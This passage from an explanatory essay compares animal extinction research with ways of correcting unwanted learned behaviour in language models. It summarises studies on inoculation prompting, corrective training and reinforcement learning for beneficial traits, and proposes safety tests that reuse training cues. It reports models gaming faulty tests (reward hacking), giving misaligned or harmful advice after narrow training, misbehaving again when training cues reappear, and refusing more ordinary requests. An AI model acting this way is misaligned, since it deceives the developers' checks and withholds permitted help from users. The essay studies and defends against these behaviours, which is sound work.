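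Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose a fix called stratified inoculation. It requires a few clean examples, which show the wanted behavior without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, 5% of the distinct examples were clean. They repeated these to fill a quarter of the training data and paired them with a wide range of prompts that didn't request the unwanted behavior. Some prompts were general ("Be helpful"), some stated irrelevant facts, such as how long honey keeps, and others asked for the opposite behavior. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

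The method reduced the unwanted behavior under ordinary prompts in all six of their experiments. Three involved harmful advice:

| Subject | Harmful advice score, ordinary inoculation | Harmful advice score, stratified | Misaligned answers, ordinary inoculation | Misaligned answers, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sports | 62.5 | 31.6 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Finance | 79.1 | 28.6 | 28.5% | 12.6% |
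| Medicine | 72.9 | 29.7 | 29.3% | 10.6% |

The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers, which left only about a third of the stratified model's answers in the finance experiment. A model trained entirely on clean financial examples had a misalignment rate of 17.4%, so the measure must partly reflect something other than the harmful advice.

The researchers also tested whether prompt variety mattered by pairing the clean examples, without any repetition, with either one neutral prompt or many different ones. The varied prompts reduced the unwanted behavior more on average. This supports the earlier prediction that contrast should work better when the clean examples cover many situations, though these models learned by imitation rather than from reward.

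Stratified inoculation doesn't remove the behavior under the inoculation prompt. For example, a model that had learned to write in capital letters still scored 90.6 out of 100 for capitals when that prompt requested them. When the researchers replaced some of the bad examples under that prompt with clean ones, the behavior under it declined roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

Gautam and Shah (2026) instead take about 200 answers that an inoculated model gives without the inoculation prompt, then train it to give the same answers with the prompt. In three open models that had learned to give dangerous sports advice, this reduced misalignment under the prompt from 28.9–40.4% to almost zero. Training on a similar amount of ordinary instruction data was less effective.

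This resembles extinction in the original context, since the cue from the bad training is present during the correction. Gautam and Shah also tested the corrected models under 17 other prompts, so the design is close to the missing AAB test. Misbehavior generally became rarer under those prompts, whereas AAB renewal would have made it more common under at least some of them. For the models trained on sports advice, the misbehavior rate was at most 3% under paraphrases and indirect versions of the inoculation prompt. But inoculation had already kept misbehavior low under many of these prompts, so there was less of it to return than in a rat that had been pressing a lever everywhere.

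### Does rewarded good behavior spread and last?

Another approach is to strengthen good behavior so that it spreads further than any quirk. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations from fields such as health, law and engineering. The reward favored traits such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious harm. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

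The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behavior, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. The improvement did not appear when the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, so it came from what they rewarded rather than from the topics of the conversations.

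In a stricter test, all the added conversations concerned health, yet the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which resemble the broken prime test, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Rewarded behavior can spread from medical conversations to programming, which seems much further than a rat's lever pressing spreads between chambers. This doesn't establish that an accidental reward error would spread as far, because the researchers consistently rewarded several related traits, whereas a single faulty test rewards one trick.

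The new model also kept more of its good behavior when prompted to behave badly. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the new model's average score on health tests fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt that asked for careful medical advice improved both models about equally, so the new model had not just become less responsive to prompts.

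Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained the new model and a model that had received no reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The new model learned to do this almost as well as the other. Its score on one standard health test fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the other model. But on a general test of misalignment, its score fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36, so the bad behavior was more local. Because the other model had received no reinforcement learning, the protection might come from extensive reinforcement learning of any kind.

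The new model also refused more requests, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusing more doesn't explain most of the improvement, since the new model did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions both models had answered.

### Which animal methods have a counterpart?

Some of the methods from animal research have approximate counterparts in language models, although none of the studies set out to copy them. These pairings are inferences:

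| Method in animals or people | Closest test in language models |
|---|---|
| Extinction in several contexts | Clean examples under many prompts, but during the original training rather than afterwards |
| Extinction where the behavior was learned | Gautam and Shah's training under the inoculation prompt |
| Very long extinction | Up to 10,000 good conversations after insecure code, which left a small effect of the coding prompt |
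| Rewarding an alternative | Rewards for beneficial behavior, but not as a correction for an existing quirk |
| A reminder of extinction | None found |

Developers could easily test a reminder by putting the same short sentence in every prompt during corrective training, then adding it to the system prompt when the model is in use. If the comparison with animals holds, the sentence should make the quirk less likely to return in a new context. Researchers would need to compare it with an equally familiar sentence from another part of training, and check what happens when a customer removes it. An ordinary instruction not to cheat differs from this kind of reminder because the model may never have encountered it during correction.

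Resurgence also seems untested. An experiment could reward a model for honest solutions until it stops using an exploit, then stop rewarding those solutions while still giving no reward for the exploit. If the exploit came back, the correction would have depended on continued reward for honest solutions.

### Testing with cues from training

Several of these methods can leave a model that behaves well under ordinary prompts and badly under cues from its training, so safety tests should include those cues. Dubiński and colleagues point out that somebody who doesn't know the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that there are too many possible cues to test them all. But developers have access to their own training environments. When they find a reward error, they can save the system prompt, tools, file layout and the wording that described the grader for these tests.

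For the broken prime test, researchers could keep the instructions and the visible test file but ask for an unrelated function. They could also keep the coding format but ask a question unrelated to programming, to check whether the misbehavior extends beyond code. They should pair each cue with several kinds of task, because a quirk may depend on a particular combination of cue and task.

Developers should run the same tests on a copy of the model that never encountered the reward error, as a control. They also need to test under entirely new prompts to look for ABC and AAB renewal. They should keep some of the training cues out of the corrective training. If they correct the model on every cue they know about, they will have no familiar cue left to test whether the correction generalizes beyond its own examples.
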